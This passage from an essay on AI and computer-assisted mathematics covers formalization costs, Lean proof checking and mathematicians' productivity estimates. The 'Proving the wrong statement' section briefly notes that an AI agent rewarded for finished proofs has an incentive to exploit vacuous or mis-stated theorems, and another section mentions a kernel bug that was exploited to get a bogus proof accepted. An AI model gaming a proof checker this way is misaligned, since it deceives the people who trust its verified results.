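The four colour proof changed later work, mostly on colouring maps. *The Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1994) gave a simpler proof with 633 configurations. The team had spent a week trying to check the original before giving up, and their own proof took a year. It also yielded a faster way to colour a given map of n countries, in time that grows as n² rather than n⁴ as with Appel and Haken's method. By Wilson's figures, this cuts the time for 1,000 countries from eleven and a half days to one second. In 2026 Inoue and colleagues reduced the growth to n log n, using more than 8,200 configurations, some with rings of 18. All their checks ran in a couple of hours on a machine with 256 cores. *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same team then reached growth proportional to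 n, the best possible.

Some mathematicians feared that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem would harm later work. One head of department refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He argued that no first-rate mathematician would now work on the problem, because they could no longer get credit for being first, so a decent proof might never be found. No proof without a computer has appeared since, but none had appeared in the previous 124 years either.

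These cases suggest that we should count computer-assisted proofs as additional results, separate from any speedup, and expect them only where people can reduce a problem to a finite check. Their value also depends on what mathematicians want from a proof.

### Truth without understanding

Paul Halmos said that the four colour proof relied on an oracle, and he added, "down with Oracles!" He objected that consulting an oracle is not mathematics, though, as Olsen and Odden point out, he did not doubt that the theorem was true. In 1990 he still found it hard to say what anyone had learned from the proof (quoted in Bellenot's *Color My World*). The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that the answer looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", since the proof shows that an unavoidable list of reducible configurations exists but not why.

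William Thurston argued more generally for the value of understanding, and Klowden and Tao restate his argument. A good proof explains how its assumptions lead to the conclusion and which steps are essential. Readers can then judge where else the method might apply and whether the argument would survive a small mistake. If providing this explanation is most of what a proof is for, a theorem is worth much less to the field without it.

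Defenders of computer proofs often reply that machines are more reliable than people, and the history supports them. Appel's daughter Laurel found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors, in 700 pages of the written argument. Robertson and colleagues worried mainly about the hand-checked discharging, and they gave that part to a computer as well. But this reply doesn't answer Halmos, because his complaint wasn't about errors.

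A better reply is that much of the understanding comes from the reduction, which people can read. Haken found that he could easily replace a failed configuration with others, and he concluded that the argument was very stable. Later proofs support this. Robertson and colleagues needed 633 configurations, and *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) uses 2,822 of a more restricted type. If so many different lists work, the proof's success looks less like the monstrous coincidence Stewart described. Inoue and colleagues prove that the number of separate places where one can simplify a map grows in proportion to its size, whereas earlier proofs guaranteed only one such place. Apart from the running of the programs, they wrote the argument for people to read and understand. It explains much better why the method succeeds, but the reader still has to trust a computer on the 8,200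 configurations.

The Pythagorean proof offers much less. Heule and colleagues describe such output as "a giant heap of random information", although the proof's last step is easy to follow. In every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, while 625 and 7,800 have the other. Both 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² equal 7,825², so the number 7,825 can have neither colour. Only the computation shows why those four numbers must be coloured that way. Heule and colleagues leave open whether a proof that people could read exists, so a proof like this one may be the only kind possible.

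## What does it cost to have a computer check a proof, and how fast is that cost falling?

Readers of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture had to trust the long programs behind it. With a proof assistant, they need to trust only one small program, the kernel, which does all the checking. Until recently, experts needed months or years to put a major proof into a form that a kernel would accept. AI agents now do it in days or weeks, for about $10,000 to perhaps a few million dollars.

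### How the checking works

Suppose someone wants Lean to check that the sum of two even numbers, m and n, is even. The proof takes three instructions:

1. Because m and n are even, choose a and b so that m = a + a and n = b + b.
2. Offer a + b as the number whose double is m + n.
3. Show that (a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b).

Lean checks step 1 against the definition of "even". After step 2, only the equation in step 3 remains to be proved. A person sees at once that it holds, but the kernel needs the individual rules for reordering and regrouping sums. The user can name these rules one by one or call a tactic, a command that searches for them. If the user had mistakenly offered a × b in step 2, the equation in step 3 would have been false, and no tactic could have proved it.

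A tactic can be very complicated, or even call a language model, without making the result less reliable, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic finds. The kernel treats a statement as a specification and a proof as an object that has to meet it, much as a compiler rejects code that passes a word to a function that takes a number. Hariharan (2026), in *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, traces this idea to Automath, which the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn created in 1967.

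### Why formalization slowed research down

A formal proof must spell out the steps that a published proof leaves to its readers, and it can cite only results that someone has already formalized. Early users therefore had to formalize a good deal of undergraduate mathematics before they could start on anything recent. The software was also hard to use. In *Embracing AI and Formalization*, Alper (2025) recalls finding Lean "extremely finicky, difficult even to install, immensely time-consuming".

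The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the informal proof it translates. The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk measured it on compressed files, so that wordy notation wouldn't inflate it, and got about 4. The extra time was a much bigger burden than the extra length. Wiedijk estimated in the 2000s that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week of full-time work.

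At that rate, a 20-page paper would take 800 hours to formalize. If the paper took 100 hours, as in the earlier examples, the total would be 900 hours, a speedup of 0.11. Few mathematicians would spend that long formalizing a new result, and most of the early projects dealt with theorems proved long before.

### The large projects done by hand

The odd-order theorem states that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning it can be broken down into commutative pieces. Walter Feit and John Thompson proved it in 1963, in 255 pages. Georges Gonthier and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the French institute INRIA finished formalizing it in 2012. Their version has about 150,000 lines and 13,000 theorems, according to *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015). The work took 15 people six years. If all of them had worked full time, that would be 90 person-years,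 or about 18 weeks for each page of the original. The true figure must be lower, but it would have to be far lower to match Wiedijk's figure of one week per page.

Hales had a more pressing reason to formalize. The referees of his proof of the Kepler conjecture said they were 99% certain of it but could not check everything. He started the Flyspeck project in 2003 to remove the remaining doubt, and finished it in 2014 with 21 co-authors. Similarly, Peter Scholze posed the Liquid Tensor Experiment in December 2020 because he wanted a check on a difficult theorem of his own, on which he planned to build a new approach to geometry. Alper reports that a team led by Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz reached the first target within six months and completed the project within a year and a half.

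The last two projects in the table are by Terence Tao and his collaborators. The polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa theorem describes sets of numbers whose sums take unusually few values. The Equational Theories Project was an effort to determine which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others, about 22 million questions in all.

| Project | Years | People | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-order theorem | 2006–2012 | 15 | 6 years |
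| Kepler conjecture (Flyspeck) | 2003–2014 | 22 | 11 years |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | 2020–2022 | A team with two leaders | 1.5 years |
| Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa theorem | 2023 | 20 to 30 | 3 weeks |
| Equational Theories Project | 2024–2025 | Dozens | 7 months |

The theorems differ too much for the last column to be read as a smooth trend. The Freiman-Ruzsa proof was short and needed little that Lean's library, Mathlib, didn't already contain. Still, its formalisation shows that by 2023 a well-organised group could write a computer-checkable proof of a new theorem by hand before a journal's referees had got far with it.

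### Autoformalization

In January 2024 Tao and Alex Kontorovich set out to formalize the strong prime number theorem, which says how accurately a standard formula counts the primes. They had made only partial progress after 18 months. In September 2025 the company Math, Inc. announced that its AI agent Gauss, with guidance from experts, had finished the formalization in three weeks. It took about 25,000 lines of Lean.

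The projects then grew quickly. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026), agents running Claude 4.5 Opus worked through a whole textbook and produced 130,000 lines. In August 2026 an internal Anthropic model formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that this took 11 days and produced 13 million lines. People sometimes decided what the agents should work on first, but they contributed no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the single line that states the theorem. A week later, a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) said the result had "hardly caused a stir".

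Others followed within weeks. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes how mathematicians and agents did most of the work in half a month. They mainly followed a book of more than 500 pages, which at Wiedijk's rate would have taken one person about ten years to formalize. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) covers the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 journal pages. The company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days.

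Few of these projects have published a price. The clearest figure comes from Resolution, a nonprofit founded by alignment researchers, which in October 2026 formalized Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities. A curve that crosses itself has a singular point at the crossing, and one can remove it by pulling the two strands apart in an extra dimension. Hironaka proved that something similar works for shapes defined by polynomial equations in any number of dimensions. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 478*, one researcher first worked with agents on a 112-page plan that divided the proof into small steps. An orchestrating agent then assigned the steps to other agents, which did the mathematics, wrote the Lean code and checked that the work stayed on track. The project took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 in tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge)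 and produced about 600,000 lines of code.

Two smaller projects also recorded their costs. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports $20,206 for a library on tensor networks, a mathematical tool used in quantum physics. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports $10,182 for formalizing a theorem about quantum computation, but this figure excludes the fixed-price subscriptions that some of its agents ran on.

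| Formalization | Date | Time taken | Lines of Lean | Token spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem | September 2025 | 3 weeks | 25,000 | Not published |
| Tensor network theory | July 2026 | Not published | About 225,000 | $20,206 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | August 2026 | 11 days | 13 million | Not published |
| Core theorem behind MIP* = RE | September 2026 | Not published | 126,367 | $10,182 plus subscriptions |
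| Resolution of singularities | October 2026 | About a week | 600,000 | $135,000 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | October 2026 | 24 days | 43.1 million | Not published |

By these figures, a line of checked proof costs between 8 and 23 cents. But lines are a poor unit because AI agents write so many of them. The odd-order team wrote about 590 lines for each page of the original proof. Axiom's agents wrote about 2,900 per page for the classification, and about 2,100 when they formalized the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. These ratios suggest that formal proofs are getting longer as they get cheaper, though they aren't de Bruijn factors, which compare compressed files.

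The time needed to have a computer check a proof has fallen more clearly than the price. At a week per page, Resolution's 112-page plan would have taken one person over two years. If that person cost $2,000 a week, the work would have cost $224,000, less than twice the price of the tokens. At the odd-order project's upper limit of 18 weeks per page, it would have cost $4 million, or 30 times the price of the tokens. The second comparison is probably more accurate for research mathematics, but 30 is a high estimate because a detailed plan has more pages than the proof it describes.

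Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem may have cost more by machine than by human labor. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a grant of £1 million over five years to formalize part of a more modern proof. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he wonders whether Anthropic spent more than that in its 11-day run. The run used about six billion output tokens, 20 times as many as Resolution's. At Resolution's average cost per output token, which includes the cost of the accompanying input, it would have cost $2.7 million. Anthropic's own costs could be well below that. The model also proved the whole theorem, while Buzzard had promised only to reduce it to results known in the 1980s. Smaller theorems cost far less to formalize. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

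A proof that Lean accepts may still be of little use. In February 2026 Math, Inc. formalized Maryna Viazovska's theorems on the densest packings of spheres in higher dimensions, while a team of mathematicians was still working on the same task. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard et al., 2026) reports that the team tried to clean up the AI's code for the eight-dimensional case, found this more trouble than it was worth, and redid the work from scratch, still with a lot of help from AI. Buzzard found a similar problem with the Fermat proof, which takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib on a machine with 96 cores. People who want definitions and lemmas they can build on will therefore pay more than the table suggests.

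### One theorem, formalized twice

The odd-order theorem is the best direct comparison, because a second team formalized it with AI. The team, mostly from Tsinghua University, built a system called FormaTheoria that starts from the original books and papers. According to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), the system took seven months, from January to August 2026, to formalize the odd-order theorem and three further theorems that build on one another. It drew on 1,037 pages of literature and produced 994,000 lines of code.

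Calendar time fell tenfold, from six years to seven months. The report names six team members. If all six worked full time, they spent 3.5 person-years, compared with at most 90 for the 2012 project, so labour fell by at most a factor of 26.

The 26-fold figure is too low in one respect, because the seven months also covered three other theorems. It is too high in others. Gonthier's team had to formalize much of the basic algebra themselves, whereas FormaTheoria could start from Mathlib. The Gonthier team's code has also been public since 2012, so the language models had probably been trained on a complete formal proof of the theorem, written for another proof assistant. The figure also leaves out the cost of tokens and counts people rather than hours worked, which probably overstates the labor in the older project more than in the newer one. A fall in cost of between 10-fold and 100-fold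 seems reasonable. A 26-fold fall spread evenly over 14 years would be about 21% a year, but the formalization of the strong prime number theorem suggests that most of the fall came after the middle of 2025.

Even a very large drop in the time needed for formalization would do little directly to speed up research. If formalizing a 20-page paper took no time, the mathematician's speedup would rise from 0.11 to 1, the same as without formalization. It would exceed 1 only if the formal proof saved work elsewhere.

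### What a checked proof is good for

Having a computer check a proof can save the work of refereeing it. In *Resolutions*, Bhatt and Kollár (2026) posted 4.5 million lines of Lean from an anonymous contributor. The code contains a proof of resolution of singularities in number systems that Hironaka's theorem doesn't cover, where mathematicians had long failed to find a general proof. Bhatt and Kollár's computer took several days to compile it. Few mathematicians would have read a conventional proof of that length from an unknown author, but anyone with a large enough computer can check this one.

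How much this trust is worth depends on how much doubt there was. Buzzard was 99.9% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem, and says that mathematicians learned essentially nothing about it from the formal proof. OpenAI's 2026 proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time also came with a Lean proof. Avigad and colleagues call the written version "mostly incomprehensible", but because of the Lean proof they see little doubt that the result is correct. Formalization also finds errors in old work. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for one of the theorems behind the classification. They avoided the problem by using a different argument.

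The kernel can be wrong too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of code that exploited a bug to make Lean accept a bogus proof. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. The usual protection is to run the proof through a second checker that other people wrote, since the same trick is unlikely to fool both. Anthropic used two for its Fermat proof.

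Formalization also lets strangers divide up the work. Once a lemma has a precise statement, one person can prove it while another uses it, and neither has to trust the other. Tao could accept contributions to the Equational Theories Project from people he had never met because Lean checked them. AI agents benefit too. Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat failed when the agents lost track of the project. The agents later succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of which statements depend on which. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) describes the platform as breaking a theorem into small pieces that people and agents can work on in parallel. But FormaTheoria's parallel version ran only 4.2 times faster than its serial one, and it still had to make changes that might affect the whole project one at a time.

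The third use is in training AI. A kernel needs little computation to accept or reject a proof, so developers can let a model attempt millions of proofs and reward the ones that pass. Alper explains that a proof can be treated like a game of chess or Go, with logical steps as the moves. Google DeepMind appears to have used this approach in the system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Models can also use the kernel's feedback while solving problems. Anthropic reports that Claude seems to test its ideas on new problems by writing partial Lean proofs. Researchers in conceptual alignment could use this feedback only where they can turn their questions into theorems.

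### Proving the wrong statement

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that this statement is the one the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an attempted statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

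That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A faulty statement that is true is worse, because it can be proved. For example, any theorem about all even primes greater than 2 is easy to prove, because there are no such primes. An AI agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to find such gaps. A statement can also be correct but weaker than the one in the paper. Of the roughly 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

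The objection is easy to meet for some theorems. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and uses only whole numbers and powers, and a program confirmed that Anthropic's version matches the one in Mathlib, which experts have checked. The odd-order theorem is nearly as simple to state. *FormaTheoria* (2026) points out that its statement needs only a finite group, an odd number of elements and solvability, all of which Mathlib defines. A reader can ignore the hundreds of thousands of lines of proof, because if the kernel accepts them, the theorem is true even if a definition used only inside the proof is wrong.

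Definitions in the theorem's statement do have to be right, and there can be many of them. The classification of finite simple groups is the theorem that every such group is on a certain list, which includes 26 exceptional groups with complicated descriptions. Axiom's version uses about 5,600 lines of code to define the list. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups carefully. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that they are correct. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would have been false and the agents could not have proved it. This is good evidence but incomplete, because the proof could still succeed if a definition were so loose that it let extra groups onto the list.

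One way to test definitions is to prove familiar facts about them. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the exceptional groups and proves each one's size and simplicity. Proving that Axiom's definitions describe the same groups would be a strong check on both. Agents can also do some of the checking. In the Fermat run, they usually examined one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones early.

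Somebody still has to read the final statement, and the effort this takes has fallen least. *EconCSLib* (2026) covers 24 papers in economics and computer science, 20 of them formalized in full, in 986,391 lines of Lean. The code compiles, and a language model has judged that it matches the papers. A person who can read Lean still has to confirm that match, which the project calls the expensive step.

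## How much faster do individual mathematicians work with language models?

Language models can help with far more of a mathematician's job than computer algebra or proof assistants did, including finding half-remembered theorems, writing programs and drafting proofs. Even so, two detailed estimates of the overall gain, both from the second half of 2026, are about 15% and 50%. Two computer scientists report a much larger gain on a single paper. All of these are people's own estimates, and software developers badly overestimated their gain in an experiment that compared such estimates with measured times.

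### Why Pixton gains only 15%

The lowest figure comes from Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan. In *Large Language Models in Math*, Pixton (2026) writes that the models speed up his research by no more than about 15%, although he uses them fairly often. By the formula in the first section, they save at most about 13% of the time his research used to take. The main bottleneck is his own understanding, which depends mostly on how long he has spent thinking about the mathematics or discussing it with colleagues.

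Most of the help he gets is technical. When an example is too messy to compute by hand, he describes the calculation to a coding agent and gets a program in a fraction of the time. He has to check the results, but no more than he would with his own code. He also uses models to draw diagrams and format slides.

Pixton also saves time on literature search. In August 2025 he suspected that every connected network of points had a natural vector space of polynomials whose dimension was the number of spanning trees. A spanning tree connects all the points without forming a loop, so a triangle has three, one for each side left out. Keywords don't help much in finding something that may have an unfamiliar name, but by asking a model he immediately got very close to what he was looking for. Still, searching and coding never took up much of his time, so he can't save much by doing them faster.

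Help with understanding would be more useful, and Pixton has tried three ways of getting it. The first is to ask a model to explain someone else's paper. He finds that models do this poorly, either burying the important points in detail or shortening the paper until the summary is wrong or meaningless. He thinks such summaries are dangerous because a reader can miss a condition that the main theorem needs, and he would rather skim the introduction.

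Models work better as sanity checkers. Pixton asks them whether a statement he has arrived at is false for some simple reason, or follows from a standard argument he has forgotten. For example, he asked whether any convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, can be cut into the equivalent of triangles without adding corners. (A polygon can be cut this way by drawing lines from one corner to all the others.) But he first has to write a self-contained description of the problem, often with specialised notation, and a serious answer can take up to three hours, so he tends to ask when he is about to take a break. Writing the description is often enough to clear up his confusion, and he would be checking these statements himself anyway.

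Pixton's third use is to have a model solve a hard problem, and he has had little success with this. He admires some of the famous results that AI found largely alone, but says that success is rare on problems that people have reason to think are hard. Many of his own questions are also open-ended, such as "come up with a good formula for X", and models have some trouble with these.

Such a question differs from a request for a proof because a correct answer can still be useless. Suppose someone wants a good formula for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. One answer is n(n + 1)/2, and another is to take the sum up to n − 1 and add n. A proof assistant could confirm either, but the second is useless to anyone who wants the sum up to a million. Choosing between them requires knowing what the formula is for, and in research mathematicians may not know whether a good formula exists.

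Pixton once asked a model to prove a statement by an approach he suggested. The model's proof had four substantial steps. The first contained a small observation he had missed, but the other three relied on believable lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to understand the lemmas and get the model to repair them, then gave up and found a better argument himself. He would have done better to take the observation and ignore the rest. In a working year of 230 days, a 15% speedup is worth about 35 days. If a failure like this takes three days, four of them would use up a third of the gain.

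### Why dynomight gains 50%

The pseudonymous blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates a gain of around 50%, even though AI can now often do in minutes what used to take hours. The explanation is much like Pixton's. Mathematicians also have to think of theorems worth proving, write them down and reorganise the argument until it is clear, and AI is still bad at some of this. Similarly, a plane that flew ten times faster would shorten the door-to-door journey from London to Rome by much less, because passengers would still have to get to the airport and wait to board.

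A speedup of 1.5 cuts working time by a third. Pixton and dynomight could be using equally good tools and still differ this much. If a model does its share of the job 20 times faster, that share must have taken 35% of dynomight's old working time and at most 14% of Pixton's. Even if the model did that share instantly, the speedups would rise only to 1.54 for dynomight and at most 1.16 for Pixton. To gain much more, they would have to give the model more of the job.

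How much mathematicians could hand over to AI depends on what they count as doing mathematics. In dynomight's view, it must at least include understanding the result, which limits how fast a person can work however good AI becomes. But dynomight guesses that people could work a lot faster than they do now without reaching that limit. The present 50% gain comes from automating parts of a routine that mathematicians developed before AI. Dynomight points out that if batteries suddenly cost 1% as much, people would redesign the whole energy system around them. Mathematicians haven't yet redesigned their work around proofs that are easy to produce.

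### Tao's richer papers

In March 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Terence Tao when AI would make him twice as productive. Tao answered that productivity isn't really one-dimensional. He said the kind of paper he writes now would take him five times longer without AI, because it contains more code, plots and numerical evidence, and involves a deeper literature search. But without AI he wouldn't write papers that way. If he used AI to redo one of his 2020 papers to its original standard, he would save little time, because he still solves the hardest part of a problem with pen and paper.

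An example with invented hours shows how both statements can be true. Suppose one of Tao's current papers takes 100 hours. He spends 79 on the central problem, where AI doesn't help, and 21 on extras, which AI makes 20 times faster. Without AI, the extras would take 420 hours and the whole paper about 500, so the speedup is 5. Suppose the 2020 version had the same central problem but fewer extras, which would take 10 hours without AI. AI would cut the total from 89 hours to 79.5, a speedup of 1.12. AI can therefore make today's papers five times faster to produce without helping with the central problem.

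The real gain depends on how much the extras are worth. Kwa gives a formula for such cases, which generalises Amdahl's law:

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the speedup in useful output, β is the share of working time that went to the tasks AI helps with before AI was used, and g is the speedup on those tasks. σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. At σ = 0 the formula becomes Amdahl's law, which gives U = 1.12 in the example, where β is 10/89 and g is 20. As σ approaches 1, the Cobb-Douglas case from the first section, U approaches 1.40. Unless extra plots and references are very good substitutes for new ideas, the gain is much closer to dynomight's figure than to 5.

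Tao also uses AI to discard bad ideas. *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026), a report on OpenAI's own forum, quotes him as saying at a conference in the same month that AI now "saves more time than it wastes" in those fields. Tao can have AI test an idea instead of spending hours finding out that it fails immediately, so he can try "crazier things". Macsyma helped Odlyzko in the same way by showing him that the statement he was trying to prove was false. But Tao told Patel that when an argument has holes that no known method fills, following up a model's suggestions often wastes more time than it saves.

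These remarks may already be out of date. In September, Tao (2026) wrote that promising problems had become the scarce resource, because AI can now solve so many of the known ones. In *Math 2.0*, a set of slides from October, Tao (2026) describes an "era of proof abundance" in which people with enough computing power can quickly solve many open problems once thought difficult, increasingly without special expertise. He adds that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computation. If proofs have become that much easier to get, AI may now also be speeding up the central part of his work, which it had not done in March.

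### A paper in three weeks

The largest reported gain is from the summer of 2025, when dynomight still regarded the models as "interesting toys". In *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, Kearns and Roth (2026), who work on machine learning theory, say that they used AI agents to write a mathematical paper in three weeks instead of the months it would normally have taken. They found that the tools could write a rigorous proof from only a high-level sketch.

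If "months" means two to six months, the speedup was a factor of about 3 to 9. But this is a single paper, and people are more likely to write about a project that went well. The figure also compares calendar time, so it could include changes in how many hours a week the two worked. Someone also had to think of the proof sketches, and a researcher who already has a good sketch has done part of what Pixton finds slow.

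| Estimate | Date of the experience | Speedup | Working time saved | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixton | August 2026 | At most 1.15 | At most 13% | All his research |
| dynomight | October 2026 | 1.5 | 33% | "Doing math" as a whole |
| Tao, speaking to Patel | March 2026 | Slightly above 1 | Little | A paper like those he wrote in 2020 |
| Tao, speaking to Patel | March 2026 | 5 | 80% | A paper like those he writes now |
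| Kearns and Roth | Summer 2025 | About 3 to 9 | About 65% to 90% | One paper, in calendar time |

The two whole-job estimates are the most useful for a forecast, because they include the work that AI doesn't help with. But two people are too few to show what is typical, and Pixton himself expects the benefit to vary greatly with the person and the type of problem.

### What early-career mathematicians report

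Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed graduate students and postdocs because much of the public discussion has come from famous mathematicians with secure jobs. Their paper, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), reports 268 responses collected through an online form between 17 September and 8 October 2026. About 85% of the respondents were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. They came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, and most worked in pure mathematics.

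The form spread through departmental email lists, group chats and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an "informal temperature check". Almost all the answers came in before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematical results.

Of the 266 survey respondents who answered a question about their careers, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. AI use was common. About 85% of respondents answered a question about which tasks they used it for, and most of the others used it very little. Of the 181 who said how they paid for a subscription, 62% paid at least part of it themselves. This suggests that they find AI useful, but it is weak evidence of a speedup, because some may be paying mainly to keep up with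 others. One respondent would strongly prefer never to use AI in mathematics but felt pressure to use it because competitors did.

The survey had no question about how much faster AI made people's research, so it can't provide an average speedup, but it does show that their experiences differ widely. Brandenberger and colleagues published a random selection of about half the written comments. One person reported that proving a lemma, which might once have taken a few days, could now take an hour. Another, whose research consists largely of programming, wrote code dozens or hundreds of times more efficiently but couldn't review all of it, and found the loss of control depressing. A third said that AI often slowed the work down while sounding as though it was helping. It invented programming commands and gave wrong definitions, and checking its answers took longer than consulting books and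 professors. A fourth asked for a proof of one small lemma, received a faulty one and called the attempt a complete waste of time and money.

The large figures in these comments are speedups on individual tasks, so they are weak evidence of how much faster the whole job gets. The comments also describe drawbacks that a mathematician could easily miss when estimating the time saved. One respondent had overlooked obvious ideas because it is hard to keep looking for a sixth idea after AI has suggested five. Another had begun asking AI to explain arguments in papers step by step, and found it harder each time to work through one unaided. If understanding is the main bottleneck, as Pixton says, mathematicians may later lose some of the hours they save this way.

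Other people's use of AI can also slow a mathematician down. One respondent's project had stalled for several weeks because a relevant AI-generated paper was so unclear that even its human authors couldn't explain it well. Fear that AI would solve the problem first had also discouraged the respondent from at least two projects. An estimate of how much AI helps its user would not include either loss.

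### How far to trust these estimates

The mathematician Daniel Litt told the research group Epoch AI that many people talk about accelerating science without trying to test it rigorously. He was happy to believe that AI removes some friction, but he doubted that research speeds up if AI makes it easier to find lemma 3.7 in a paper but not to have a good idea.

The best-known rigorous test involved software developers. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks they intended to do, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers thought AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, and the gap between that belief and the measured slowdown is the 40-point overestimate mentioned in the first section.

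Someone who thinks their work takes 0.79 times as long, when it actually takes 1.19 times as long, has overestimated the speedup by a factor of 1.5. If the mathematicians made the same mistake, dynomight's whole reported gain would disappear and Pixton would be working more slowly than before. That correction is probably too large, because the models of early 2025 were much weaker, and Pixton gives his 15% as an upper limit and describes in detail the time he has wasted.

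METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, a speedup of about 1.22, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. One developer said he avoided submitting work that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

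Leaving out even a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one that AI cuts from 20 hours to two. AI reduces the total time from 38 hours to 20, a speedup of 1.9. If the developer leaves that last task out of the trial, the trial will show no speedup. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble recording how long each task took.

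Surveys avoid that problem, but they again rely on unreliable estimates. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, seven people claimed that AI had made their work at least ten times more valuable on two or more of the survey's measures. METR could examine public results from two of these people and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, but they may also have overcorrected or done different work.

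None of the estimates in the table comes from a controlled trial with mathematicians, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one. In May 2026 METR knew of only one study in any field that had compared people's estimates of AI's benefit with experimental results from the same people, and that was its own 2025 trial with developers.

Repeating that trial in mathematics would be hard. A developer can complete dozens of tasks in a few months, while a mathematician may spend the same time on one theorem. Having a mathematician prove the same theorem twice, once with AI and once without, wouldn't be a fair comparison, because the first attempt would help with the second. Mathematicians who rely on AI might also refuse to give it up for half their problems.

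A newer design avoids some of these difficulties by giving everyone the same task and letting everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. This speedup comes from using a better model, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

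Mathematicians could run a similar trial on well-posed problems and check the answers with a proof assistant. For open-ended questions like Pixton's, experts would have to judge whether one formula was better than another, ideally without knowing which model each participant had used.

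## What do AI-made discoveries cost, and how often do attempts succeed?

Personal estimates like Pixton's leave out the open problems that a language model settles by itself. For those, a forecaster needs to know how often attempts succeed and how much each success costs. In the largest effort with a known number of attempts, which OpenAI published in October 2026, about 6% of attempts produced a full solution. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost very roughly $1,700 to $17,000 in computing.

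### From hints to whole proofs

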